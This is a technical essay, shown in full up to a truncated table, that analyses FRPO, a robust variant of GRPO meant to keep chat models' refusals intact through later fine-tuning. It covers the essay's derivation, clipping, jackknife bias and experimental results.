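Half of this claim is easy to prove. For any $Q$ in the ball, the divergence minus $\rho$ is at most zero, so

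$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)]-\rho\big) \;\ge\; F_\lambda(\pi_\theta) - \lambda\rho$$

Every value of $\lambda$ thus gives a lower bound on the robust reward. *Strong duality* means that the best of these bounds is exact. It holds here because the inner problem is convex (the expected reward is linear in $L$, and $L\log L$ is convex) and because the base policy lies strictly inside the ball, since its divergence from itself is zero and the radius is positive. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) calls such a strictly feasible point a Slater point and states the theorem for convex problems in general.

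Strong duality does not apply to the outer problem of choosing weights for $\pi_\theta$, which is as non-convex as any other neural network training. It also relies on $Q$ ranging over all probability distributions. Fine-tuning can reach only the policies that the network can represent, so the robust reward may be lower than any reward fine-tuning could produce.

As $\lambda$ grows, $F_\lambda$ approaches the ordinary expected reward, which is the correct value for a ball of radius zero. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, $F_\lambda$ approaches the lowest reward among the responses that the base policy can produce for each prompt, averaged over prompts. This is the correct value for a ball large enough that the worst-case policy can give only the lowest-reward responses.

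### Two small examples

Take $\lambda = 0.2$ and compare two policies on a single prompt. One always earns 0.80, so its entropic score is also 0.80. The other earns 1 with probability 0.85 and 0 otherwise. Its mean reward is higher, but its entropic score is

$$-0.2\,\log\big(0.85\,e^{-5} + 0.15\big) \approx -0.2\,\log 0.156 \approx 0.37$$

In the average inside the logarithm, a reward of 0 gets $e^5 \approx 148$ times the weight of a reward of 1, so the failures dominate. The worst-case policy fails 96% of the time and has an expected reward of only about 0.04. The rest of the 0.37 score is the KL penalty, which is about 1.68 nats at 0.2 per nat. An entropic score is therefore not the expected reward of any particular policy. A larger $\lambda$ makes the worst case milder, and from about $\lambda = 1.5$ upwards the second policy scores higher instead.

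Now fix the radius instead, and take a policy that earns 1 except for failures in 1% of cases, which earn 0. The worst-case policy raises the failure rate to the value $q$ at which the divergence uses up the radius:

$$q\log\frac{q}{0.01} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{0.99} = \rho$$

At a radius of 0.1 nats, failures rise from 1% to about 8%, and at 0.3 nats to about 16%. At $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ nats the worst-case policy always fails, since this is the KL divergence that results from restricting a policy to responses it produced once in a hundred tries. A small KL divergence can make rare failures much more common, which is why the max-min approach puts so much weight on removing them. Cutting the initial failure rate to one in a million would raise the radius at which the worst-case policy always fails to only 13.8 nats.

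### Fixing lambda instead of the radius

Someone who wants robustness at a chosen radius has to find the best $\lambda$ for each policy that training passes through. Sabbaghi and colleagues don't do this. They treat $\lambda$ as a setting that stays constant, and since $\lambda\rho$ is then a constant too, they drop it. The objective they train is

$$J_\lambda(\theta) = F_\lambda(\pi_\theta) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

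The switch replaces a limit on drift with a price for it. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) gives the identity behind this, which in the present notation reads

$$F_\lambda(\pi_\theta) = \inf_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[r(x,y)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big]\Big\}$$

$Q$ can now be any policy, but it has to lower the reward by more than $\lambda$ for each nat of KL divergence. This form is common because it is convenient. *Robust Stochastic Outperformance under Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity* (2025) uses it to reduce computation, since a fixed radius requires a separate search for the multiplier for each candidate solution.

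The drawback of fixing $\lambda$ is that the designer no longer controls the radius. In the first example, $\lambda = 0.2$ corresponds to a radius of 1.68 nats for the policy that sometimes fails. For the constant policy, the worst-case policy doesn't move, so the radius is zero. The radius therefore changes during training as the rewards become more or less uniform. The policy with the highest $J_\lambda$ also may not have the highest robust reward at its own radius, because another policy could do better at that radius with a different $\lambda$.

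A weaker guarantee still holds, because the inequality in the duality argument is valid for every $\lambda$ and every radius. A policy with $F_{0.2} = 0.75$ therefore has a robust reward of at least $0.75 - 0.2\rho$ at any radius $\rho$, which is 0.69 at 0.3 nats. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, as they do in the safety experiments of Sabbaghi and colleagues, the bound is zero or below from 5 nats onwards, even for a perfect policy, and so adds nothing to the fact that rewards can't be negative.

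One could restore a fixed radius by adjusting $\lambda$ during training until the worst-case policy is at the chosen distance. This would require tracking only one number, but estimates of it from a few responses per prompt would be noisy. Sabbaghi and colleagues solve for the best $\lambda$ at each radius only after training, on a set of validation rewards, to check their choice.

### Mean reward minus a penalty for spread

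For large $\lambda$ the entropic objective has a simple approximation. Expanding the exponential and the logarithm in powers of $1/\lambda$ gives

$$F_\lambda(\pi_\theta) \approx \mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{2\lambda}$$

Because the logarithm applies to each prompt separately, $\mathrm{Var}(r)$ is the variance among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. It does not include differences between easy and hard prompts. The robust reward also subtracts $\lambda\rho$, and the best $\lambda$ balances the two deductions:

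$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{2\lambda^2} = \rho \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\mathrm{std}(r)}{\sqrt{2\rho}}$$

Substituting this value makes both deductions equal, and the robust reward becomes approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(r)}$$

So a policy gains robustness by raising its average reward or by making its rewards more uniform. The formula is exact if rewards are normally distributed. Otherwise, the expansion requires the standard deviation divided by $\lambda$ to be small. At the $\lambda$ that the rule selects, this ratio is $\sqrt{2\rho}$, so $\rho$ must be small. The formula also loses accuracy when most responses are good and a few are terrible, which is the usual pattern in safety. The table compares the formula with the exact solution for the policy that fails 1% of the time.

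| Radius, nats per response | Exact worst failure rate | Approximate failure rate | Exact best lambda | Lambda from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 5% | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 16% | 9% | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 4.6 | 100% | 31% | 0 | 0.03 |

The approximation is always too optimistic, and the error grows with the radius. However, the rule correctly scales $\lambda$ with the reward at any radius. If all rewards are multiplied by ten, $\lambda$ must be too for the ranking of policies to stay the same, so it makes sense to measure $\lambda$ in standard deviations of the reward.

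Sabbaghi and colleagues describe their method as a search for regions where the reward is flat. In the formula, flatness is a property of the rewards that the base policy's own responses earn, and the weights don't appear. Two policies that both refuse 99% of dangerous requests have the same entropic score, even if one loses its refusals after 25 weight updates and the other only after a thousand. The objective assumes that later fine-tuning stays in the ball, but otherwise doesn't account for which changes gradient descent can easily make. Training on it may still produce weights that are harder to disturb, but that would be an empirical finding and does not follow from the derivation.

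### Nats per response and nats per token

To choose $\lambda$ for safety training, Sabbaghi and colleagues apply the rule with a reward standard deviation of about 0.07 and the range of KL values they had measured after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.02 to 0.3. This gives

$$\frac{0.07}{\sqrt{2\times 0.3}} \approx 0.09 \qquad\text{to}\qquad \frac{0.07}{\sqrt{2\times 0.02}} = 0.35$$

Sabbaghi and colleagues got their best experimental results with $\lambda = 0.2$, which lies inside this interval, and they conclude that one can use the theory to choose $\lambda$ without a sweep over candidates. However, they measure divergence in nats per token, while $\rho$ in the derivation limits the divergence between whole responses. They do not discuss this mismatch, and the calculations that follow are not theirs.

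If all responses have 200 tokens, a limit of 0.1 nats per token is the same constraint as a limit of 20 nats per response. The rule then gives

$$\lambda = \frac{0.07}{\sqrt{2\times 20}} \approx 0.011$$

For the whole measured range, the predicted interval is roughly 0.006 to 0.025. It no longer contains 0.2, and it lies entirely below 0.05, the smallest value in their safety sweep. Shorter responses reduce the discrepancy but don't remove it. At 0.1 nats per token, even a ten-token refusal would need a $\lambda$ of about 0.05. Under the same rule, $\lambda = 0.2$ corresponds to a radius of about 0.06 nats per response, which matches the low end of the measured range only for responses of three tokens.

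Their numerical search for the best $\lambda$ avoids the error of the Taylor approximation, but it has the same problem with units if its radius is a per-token value. The corrected value of 0.011 isn't a recommendation, because at 20 nats the standard deviation divided by $\lambda$ is above 6, far outside the range where the approximation makes sense. Sabbaghi and colleagues also found that robustness declined again once $\lambda$ fell below its best value, so lowering $\lambda$ to 0.011 would probably make the trained model worse.

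The mismatch weakens the worst-case guarantee more than it weakens the method. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the surviving lower bound is vacuous from 5 nats onwards, which is 0.025 nats per token for a 200-token response. Nearly all of the measured range lies beyond that point. Choosing a better $\lambda$ for the bound wouldn't help much, because the robust reward itself is close to its minimum at such distances. At 20 nats, a policy in the ball can fail every time if the base policy fails more than once in about 485 million responses. To keep the worst-case failure rate at 10%, the base policy would have to fail with a probability of about $10^{-88}$, which no training procedure could achieve or verify.

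Setting $\lambda = 0.2$ might work because, unlike the worst-case policy's drift, most of the 20 nats of drift in ordinary fine-tuning probably comes from changes that hardly affect the reward, such as wording. A radius of 0.06 nats would let the failure rate rise from 1% to about 6%, which is a plausible amount of damage from a gentle fine-tuning run. On this reading, $\rho$ stands for the small part of the drift that affects the reward.

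The derivation supports such a reading, because both the expected reward and $F_\lambda$ depend only on how the rewards are distributed. The lower bound therefore remains valid if $\rho$ measures how far fine-tuning shifts the distribution of rewards for each prompt, which is never more than the shift in the full text. But measuring this smaller radius requires knowing the new distribution of rewards, which already gives the new average and makes a bound on it unnecessary. A plot of per-token KL doesn't show the smaller radius either. The agreement between the predicted interval and the best $\lambda$ is therefore weak evidence for the theory, and choosing $\lambda$ for a new model or reward still requires some trial and error.

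### Older versions of the same idea

The formula is much older than RLHF. Control engineers design rules for steering a system, such as an aircraft, under random disturbances. In *risk-sensitive control*, the designer minimizes the average of an exponential of the loss, so that rare large losses count for more. In *robust control*, the designer minimizes the expected loss under the worst disturbances within some distance of the assumed ones. If a KL penalty replaces the limit on distance, the two approaches lead to the same objective, by the identity that turns a penalty on drift into the entropic score.

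*Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) lists early uses of KL divergence for this purpose, including Whittle (1981) and Hansen and Sargent (2005). In the classic case of a linear system with quadratic costs and normally distributed disturbances, the worst-case distribution is still normal and linear control rules remain optimal. *Distributionally Robust LQG with Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity Sets* (2025) proves this for its version of the problem.

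Distributionally robust optimization is a general method for choosing the decision with the best result under the least favorable distribution in a set. In *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026), the uncertain distribution is a decision-maker's prior beliefs, and with KL divergence the worst prior is again an exponential tilt of the original. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) uses the same duality argument in RLHF, but its KL ball contains weightings of the text spans in a training batch, so it does not model later changes to the policy.

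In these problems, the center of the ball comes from data, nature or prior belief, and the designer cannot change it. For Sabbaghi and colleagues, the center is the policy they are training, so training can make the bad responses so rare that a tilt of a given size has little to amplify.

They set their method apart from earlier robust reinforcement learning on the grounds that it perturbs the policy, whereas the earlier work mostly perturbs the environment. Perturbing the policy is not new in itself, though. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, trained simulated robots to cope with interference in their own actions. In one version, an opponent takes over with probability $\alpha$ at each step, so the robot follows the mixture

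$$(1-\alpha)\,\pi + \alpha\,\bar\pi$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the opponent's policy. In the other version, the opponent shifts every action slightly. Tessler and colleagues prove that the mixture version is equivalent to a particular kind of uncertainty about the environment, so the line between perturbing the policy and perturbing the environment is less sharp than it looks.

The mixture allows different changes from a KL ball. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) relates it to total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any set of actions. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a policy that never complies with dangerous requests can turn into one that complies 10% of the time, whereas no KL ball of finite radius contains such a policy. If one treats a whole response as a single action, the worst case under the mixture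 is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] + \alpha\,\min_y r(x,y)$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so this objective ranks policies by their mean reward, as ordinary RLHF does. The mixture criterion becomes useful only over many steps, where a robot can avoid situations in which one bad action would be disastrous. In a KL ball, the harm depends on how often the base policy produces bad responses, so training can reduce it even when there is only one step.

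The closed form also means that Sabbaghi and colleagues don't need to train an opponent. Tessler and colleagues trained one as a second neural network and, in their main mixture setup, updated the robot's policy ten times for each update of the opponent. Both versions beat the ordinary baseline on most of the simulated tasks, even without interference. On a pole-balancing task, however, the mixture version did worse than the baseline, possibly because the opponent was too strong. In theory, the order of maximizing and minimizing makes no difference for the mixture version, but in their experiments performance fell when the opponent received more of the updates. They suggest that the robot's policy may then have received too few updates, or that training may have settled too early on a poor solution. The exponential tilt avoids this balancing problem because it is the exact worst response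 to the current policy.

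## The FRPO algorithm

Sabbaghi and colleagues optimize the entropic risk objective with Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), a modified version of GRPO. FRPO samples and scores responses exactly as GRPO does, but uses a different method to turn a group's rewards into an update.

### One training step

A step begins by freezing the current policy as $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and sampling a group of $G$ responses to each prompt. FRPO centres the rewards on the group average and then gives each response a weight that grows as its reward falls:

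$$A_i = r_i - \frac{r_1+\dots+r_G}{G}, \qquad w_i = e^{-A_i/\lambda}$$

Using the raw rewards instead would multiply all the weights in a group by the same factor, which cancels in the gradient.

The weights go into an estimate of $Z(x)$, the average inside the logarithm of the entropic objective, also known as the partition function. The responses come from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, so the estimate has to correct for any change in the policy since then. FRPO does this with GRPO's token ratios $u_{i,t}$, which it caps at $1+\epsilon$ and averages over each response:

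$$\bar u_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \min\{u_{i,t},\,1+\epsilon\}, \qquad \hat Z = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i} w_i\,\bar u_i$$

FRPO also computes $G$ leave-one-out estimates, where $\hat Z_{-j}$ is the same average without response $j$. The *jackknife*, an old statistical method for reducing bias, combines them:

$$\log\tilde Z = G\log\hat Z - \frac{G-1}{G}\sum_{j}\log\hat Z_{-j}$$

The complete objective is

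$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[-\lambda\log\tilde Z + \frac{\lambda}{G}\sum_i \bar u_i\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The sum over $\bar u_i$ is a baseline that keeps training stable, and the last term is the usual KL penalty. A gradient step on $J$ then updates the network's weights. These steps don't require extra responses or a second network.

### What happens to a group of four

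Right after sampling, all the ratios equal 1. Without the jackknife and the KL penalty, the gradient at that point is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{c_i}{|y_i|}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\Big], \qquad c_i = \lambda\Big(1-\frac{w_i}{\hat Z}\Big)$$

GRPO's gradient has the same form, with $c_i = A_i$, so we can compare the two methods by their coefficients. For a group with rewards 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, the weights at $\lambda = 0.2$ are about 0.14, 0.37, 1 and 20, so the worst response has 93% of the total weight.

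| Reward | GRPO | FRPO, λ = 0.2, no baseline | FRPO, λ = 0.2, baseline | FRPO, λ = 0.2, baseline and jackknife | FRPO, λ = 2, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.005 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | −0.014 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 0 | −0.037 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| 0 | −0.60 | −0.744 | −0.54 | −1.06 | −0.65 |

With the baseline but no jackknife, FRPO at $\lambda = 0.2$ pushes the worst response down about as hard as GRPO does. But it gives the other three almost the same coefficient, whereas GRPO gives the response that scored 1 a much larger coefficient than the one that scored 0.6. No coefficient can exceed $\lambda$, but a bad response's coefficient can be as low as $-(G-1)\lambda$. At $\lambda = 2$ the coefficients are close to GRPO's.

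The rewards in this group vary far more than they usually do in the safety experiments, where the reward standard deviation was roughly 0.05 by the end of training. So $\lambda = 0.2$ was about four standard deviations in those experiments, compared with about half of one here. To match that ratio in this group, $\lambda$ would have to be about 1.5, and the coefficients would be 0.39, 0.23, 0.05 and −0.67. FRPO therefore probably makes nearly the same update as GRPO in most groups, and the large differences come from occasional groups where one response fails badly.

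In safety training, Sabbaghi and colleagues left out the factor $\lambda$ in front of the logarithm (and presumably in front of the baseline, which wouldn't cancel otherwise). This makes the reward term five times as strong relative to the KL penalty at $\lambda = 0.2$, and half as strong at $\lambda = 2$. They compensated by tuning $\beta$ to keep the final KL divergence bounded, so values of $\beta$ aren't comparable across values of $\lambda$. They said they dropped $\lambda$ to keep the size of the gradient consistent across its values. That makes sense without the baseline, since the average coefficient is then $-\lambda$. With the baseline, dropping $\lambda$ makes the sizes less consistent in this group, where the largest coefficient in absolute value rises from 0.54 to 2.72 at $\lambda = 0.2$ and falls from 0.65 to 0.33 at $\lambda = 2$.

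### Why training collapses without the baseline

Without the baseline, the coefficient of a response is $-\lambda w_i/\hat Z$. The weights $w_i$ are exponentials and therefore positive, so every coefficient is negative, even for a perfect response. Training then pushes down the probability of every response, though it does so more strongly for bad responses than for good ones.

With infinitely many samples, this would do no harm, because the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over the policy's own responses is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. But a group contains only a few of the possible responses. When their probabilities fall, the probability of responses outside the group has to rise, and most of those are worse text. The policy tends to sample high-probability responses, so these get pushed down most often, and over many steps its output becomes more random.

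The entropy of a policy measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. When Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a model without the baseline, its entropy rose until the tokens were essentially random. The responses turned into gibberish, and the helpfulness reward collapsed.

Adding $\lambda$ to every coefficient as a baseline makes them average zero. Without the baseline, the coefficients share an offset of $-\lambda$, and this problem is worst when $\lambda$ is large. At $\lambda = 2$, they run from −1.61 to −2.65, so the offset is larger than the differences that carry information about the rewards. Adding the baseline also makes FRPO approach GRPO as $\lambda$ grows.

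Sabbaghi and colleagues say that the baseline does not change the expected gradient, but this is exactly true only if all responses have the same length. Because of the division by $|y_i|$, the baseline's expected gradient is $\lambda$ times the gradient of the average of $1/|y|$, which favors shorter responses. For large $\lambda$, the partition term contains the same gradient with the opposite sign, so the baseline mainly cancels a spurious preference for longer text.

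### The bias and the jackknife

The exact gradient of the entropic objective is $-\lambda$ times the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ under the worst-case policy $Q^*$. In other words, training should make less likely whatever the worst-case policy would write. Nobody samples from $Q^*$, so FRPO reweights samples from the base policy:

$$\hat g = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \phi_i = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

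The expected value of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the expected values, so this estimate is biased. The bias is roughly $c/G$ for some constant $c$. Sabbaghi and colleagues note that it is most serious when the group is small or when a low $\lambda$ makes a few weights very large.

The jackknife uses the fact that an estimate from $G-1$ responses has the slightly larger error $c/(G-1)$. Multiplying the full estimate by $G$ and subtracting $G-1$ times the average leave-one-out estimate gives, in expectation,

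$$G\Big(g+\frac{c}{G}\Big) - (G-1)\Big(g+\frac{c}{G-1}\Big) = g$$

The leading errors cancel, and the remaining error is of order $1/G^2$.

To test whether the jackknife matters, Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a model without it. The model's reward curves during training looked much the same, but after later fine-tuning, its reward dropped more sharply and its harmfulness rose more on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that scores how harmful a model's answers to dangerous requests are.

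However, the correction leaves most of the bias in place when failures are rare. In the earlier example, the policy fails 1% of the time, and the reward is 0 for a failure and 1 otherwise. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the exact entropic gradient lowers the odds of failure about 12 times as strongly as the gradient of the mean reward. With groups of eight, FRPO's expected gradient has only 11% of the exact gradient's strength without the jackknife and 21% with it. About 92% of the groups contain no failure, and reweighting cannot make up for responses that the policy did not produce. The $1/G^2$ rate applies to large groups, and eight is too small when only one response in a hundred fails.

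In the group of four, the jackknife also unexpectedly raises the coefficient of the mediocre response (reward 0.6) to 0.51, twice that of the best one. This happens because the jackknife subtracts the leave-one-out estimate that omits the failure, and in that estimate the mediocre response is the worst one left and has the most weight. The effect depends on the group having a single dominant failure. If a group of eight contains each of the four rewards twice, the coefficients are 0.20, 0.20, 0.19 and −0.58, in the expected order. But when failures are rare, most groups that contain any failure contain exactly one.

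In the group of four, the jackknife nearly doubles the push against the worst response, from −0.54 to −1.06. The model trained without it in the ablation may therefore have been less robust simply because training pushed failures down less, and a lower $\beta$ or $\lambda$ might have had an effect similar to the jackknife's. Sabbaghi and colleagues don't report whether the two models ended at the same KL divergence from the reference policy. The ablation is good evidence that the jackknife helps, but weaker evidence that it helps by reducing bias.

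### Averaging over tokens

The derivation uses the ratio of whole-response probabilities, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)$, which is the product of the token ratios. FRPO instead uses the average of the token ratios, $\bar u_i$. If every token in a 200-token response becomes 1% more likely, the whole response becomes about 7.3 times as likely, but $\bar u_i$ rises only to 1.01. After the first update on a batch, $\hat Z$ therefore no longer estimates the partition function in the theory.

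Both versions of the ratio equal 1 on the first update, but their gradients already differ. The gradient of the average is the gradient of the product divided by the response length. With the same coefficient, each token in a 400-token harmful answer is therefore pushed one fortieth as strongly as each token in a ten-token refusal. This is also true of GRPO, but it matters more in FRPO because FRPO relies more on its worst responses, and harmful answers are often long.

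The choice has a practical reason. A product of hundreds of ratios fluctuates wildly, and a few responses would dominate every update. There are intermediate options. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for the library that Sabbaghi and colleagues used for training, describes a GRPO variant called Group Sequence Policy Optimization, which computes one ratio per response instead of one per token. (It still rescales the ratio for length, so it isn't the ratio in the derivation either.)

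### The missing lower bound

GRPO clips the token ratios from above and below, but FRPO keeps only the upper bound. Sabbaghi and colleagues justify this by a short calculation: the weights are positive, and for any ratio $u \ge 0$

$$\min\{u,\;\mathrm{clip}(u,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\} = \min\{u,\,1+\epsilon\}$$

The identity is correct, but it changes what clipping does. PPO and GRPO maximize their objective, so taking the smaller of the two terms is the cautious choice. FRPO also takes the smaller term, but does so inside $\hat Z$, which training minimizes, so the cautious choice there would be the larger term.

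For good responses, the result is the same as in GRPO. For bad responses, the rule is reversed. If a token in a bad response has become more than $\epsilon$ more likely, GRPO still pushes its probability back down, while FRPO does not. If the token has become much less likely, GRPO stops, while FRPO keeps pushing. The logarithm strengthens this continued push. Suppose updates on the group of four have halved every token probability in the worst response and left the other responses unchanged. GRPO with $\epsilon = 0.2$ would have stopped, and GRPO without clipping would push at half strength, with an effective coefficient of −0.30. FRPO's effective coefficient, before the jackknife, goes from −0.54 to −0.60, because $\hat Z$ shrinks along with the ratio.

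Experiments with GRPO suggest that such a change could matter. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) varied the lower clipping width in mathematics training. At a width of 0.1, entropy rose throughout training, and at 0.2 or more it fell rapidly towards zero. Accuracy suffered at both extremes. A theoretical analysis in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also links a larger lower width to lower entropy, and *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) predicts that a larger width would make entropy fall faster. A larger width can still improve results. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), 0.2 worked better than 0.1, apparently because reducing the probability of bad responses more strongly helped the model learn.

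*S³-R1* (2026), a GRPO recipe for models that search for information in several steps, has a milder counterpart to FRPO's cap on bad responses that have become more likely. It limits the penalty on such responses to prevent unstable gradients, but it also keeps ordinary two-sided clipping, including the lower bound.

Some of FRPO's robustness may therefore come from harder suppression of bad responses and not from the entropic objective. Sabbaghi and colleagues report no ablation that separates the two. A natural control would be GRPO with only an upper bound. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) analyses this version mathematically, but applies the cap only to responses with a positive reward. The opposite test would be FRPO with the bound chosen by the sign of each response's coefficient, as in GRPO.

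The missing bound might also have had no effect. If training makes only one update per batch of responses, all the ratios are 1 when the gradient is computed, so no bound applies. Sabbaghi and colleagues assume a single update in their analysis, but their algorithm allows $\pi_{\text{old}}$ to lag behind for several iterations. They report neither the number of updates per batch nor $\epsilon$. They chose $\beta$ so that the final policy's entropy stayed about the same, which would limit any effect that works through entropy.

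With several updates per batch, FRPO would also no longer turn into GRPO for large $\lambda$. Once the group's average ratio $m$ is no longer 1, every coefficient contains an additional term of about $\lambda(1-1/m)$. At $\lambda = 10$ and $m = 0.98$, this term is −0.2 for good and bad responses alike, and it pushes $m$ further from 1.

The mathematics experiments provide some indirect evidence that the altered clipping alone doesn't explain the gain, at least in mathematics. FRPO at $\lambda = 10$ has the altered clipping but almost none of the extra weight on low rewards. After later fine-tuning on code, that model solved 44.5% of the test problems, compared with 42.3% for GRPO, a difference within the variation between runs. The model trained at $\lambda = 2$ solved 64.5%. The altered clipping could still add to the effect at low $\lambda$, where the worst response dominates the update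 and the altered clipping would matter most.

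## FRPO in safety training

The main test of FRPO concerns refusals. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained the same chat models with either FRPO or GRPO on the same safety data, then fine-tuned the resulting models on harmless data and compared how much of their safety remained.

### The training setup

Sabbaghi and colleagues started from two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Mistral-v0.1-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, neither of which has strong safeguards of its own. They included Mistral because its lack of strong safeguards makes the difference between FRPO and GRPO clearer, so the Mistral results probably show FRPO at its best.

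The training data were 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. Responses to harmful prompts were scored for safety, and responses to harmless prompts for helpfulness. Without the harmless prompts, a model could get a perfect reward by refusing everything. Each pass over the data used groups of eight responses per prompt. Mistral was trained for two passes, or 32,000 scored responses, and Qwen for three, or 48,000. Qwen needed the extra pass because its rewards were higher and more uniform from the start, which left less to learn from.

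Sabbaghi and colleagues tuned $\beta$ so that the trained models ended at a similar distance from their reference policies, about 0.1 nats per token. Matching the distances matters because distance itself affects robustness. When they loosened the penalty for FRPO, the policies kept a higher safety reward after later fine-tuning, as long as the looser penalty had not already hurt helpfulness or reduced entropy. They attribute this to a tight penalty leaving too little room to find policies with uniform rewards. This explanation is plausible, but a looser penalty also gives ordinary GRPO more room to make failures rare, so the result isn't specific evidence for the max-min objective.

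At the end of safety training, GRPO had a negligibly higher safety reward than FRPO, and the safety benchmarks showed no difference, so a developer testing both models before release would have had no safety reason to prefer either. FRPO earned higher rewards on harmless prompts. It puts most of its weight on low-scoring outliers, such as a needless refusal that scores close to zero in a group where the other responses score well.

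### Two measures of harm

After fine-tuning, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested the models on two public benchmarks. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests, and the *refusal rate* is the share of them that a model refuses. StrongREJECT scores how much an answer would help someone with a harmful purpose, from 0 for a refusal to 1 for an answer that is both specific and convincing. If two models each refuse half of the requests, but one gives working instructions the rest of the time and the other only rambles, the first has a much worse StrongREJECT score despite the equal refusal rates.

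Sabbaghi and colleagues don't explain how they decide what counts as a refusal on HarmBench, so their rates aren't safely comparable with those in other papers. The StrongREJECT judge supplies part of the reward in safety training, so a low StrongREJECT score could partly mean that a model has learned to score well with this judge. This doesn't bias the comparison between FRPO and GRPO, since both trained against the same judge, but HarmBench is the more independent test. Sabbaghi and colleagues mostly present the safety results as plots, which show the direction of the differences better than their size.

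### Alpaca and the choice of lambda

The first fine-tuning task was one pass of SFT on Alpaca. The learning rate was only $10^{-6}$ and stayed constant after a warm-up, so that each policy moved steadily away from its base policy. Sabbaghi and colleagues swept $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 5 and plotted the safety reward against the KL divergence. They measured the divergence on safety prompts, which keeps unrelated prompts from diluting the average.

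GRPO corresponds to an infinite $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ decreased from infinity, the safety reward at the end of fine-tuning rose to a peak and then fell. The value chosen for both models was 0.2. For Mistral, 0.5 was nearly as good, while for Qwen 0.2 had a clearer advantage.

The ranking also changed with distance from the base policy. GRPO had the highest reward near the base policy, as expected of a method that maximizes the average, but fell below FRPO further out. This crossing is weak evidence for the theory, because two curves that start almost together will cross whenever the one slightly ahead falls faster. A more specific crossing occurred on Mistral, where $\lambda = 0.2$ started slightly below $\lambda = 0.5$ and overtook it as the KL divergence grew. The derivation predicts this order, since a larger radius calls for a smaller $\lambda$, but the difference is small and comes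 from one model.

The sweep also gives better evidence for FRPO than a single FRPO run beating a single GRPO run would. Each value of $\lambda$ needs its own RLHF run, so if the differences in robustness came only from luck in training, we would expect them to vary erratically with $\lambda$. Instead, robustness rose to a peak and then declined, and the best value was the same for two different models.

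After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the FRPO models with $\lambda = 0.2$ refused more HarmBench requests than the GRPO models and had better StrongREJECT scores, for both Mistral and Qwen. But this comparison is biased toward FRPO because Sabbaghi and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by the safety reward that remained after fine-tuning on Alpaca, so the best of several FRPO models was compared with GRPO on the task used to select it. If six models differed only by normally distributed noise, the best would on average be about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean. The other tasks are a fairer test because the researchers kept $\lambda = 0.2$ for them without a new search.

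### GSM8K and the 48 settings

Next they fine-tuned the models on GSM8K solutions for one pass at a learning rate of $6\times10^{-6}$. FRPO again kept refusal rates higher and StrongREJECT scores lower than GRPO did. The gap was larger for Mistral, which also lost its safety faster than Qwen under either method. Sabbaghi and colleagues suspect this is because Mistral is worse at GSM8K, so training on the new data changes its weights more. If they are right, FRPO helps most when the new task is hard for the model, which is also when people have the most reason to fine-tune.

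Results from two recipes might not hold for others, but the 48 settings described earlier provide a broader test for Mistral. Across them, the FRPO model kept a higher safety reward than the GRPO model at a given KL divergence. Sabbaghi and colleagues say that this holds even at small divergences, whereas GRPO was ahead there in the $\lambda$ sweep. Since the two models start with almost the same reward, the results plausibly show a tie near the base policy and an advantage for FRPO at larger divergences.

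The 48 settings provide less evidence than 48 independent experiments would, because they vary the later fine-tuning but not the RLHF stage. If one safety-training run happened to produce an unusually robust policy, all the models fine-tuned from it would share that advantage.

### Whether FRPO models merely learn less

Sabbaghi and colleagues tested Mistral before and after the GSM8K fine-tuning to check that FRPO doesn't preserve safety simply by slowing down later learning. The table gives the scores in percent. IFEval measures whether a model follows explicit instructions about the form of its answer, and HumanEval consists of short programming problems. "Original" is the chat model without the additional safety training, and the FRPO model is the one with $\lambda = 0.2$.

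| Test | Original, before | Original, after | GRPO, before | GRPO, after | FRPO, before | FRPO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
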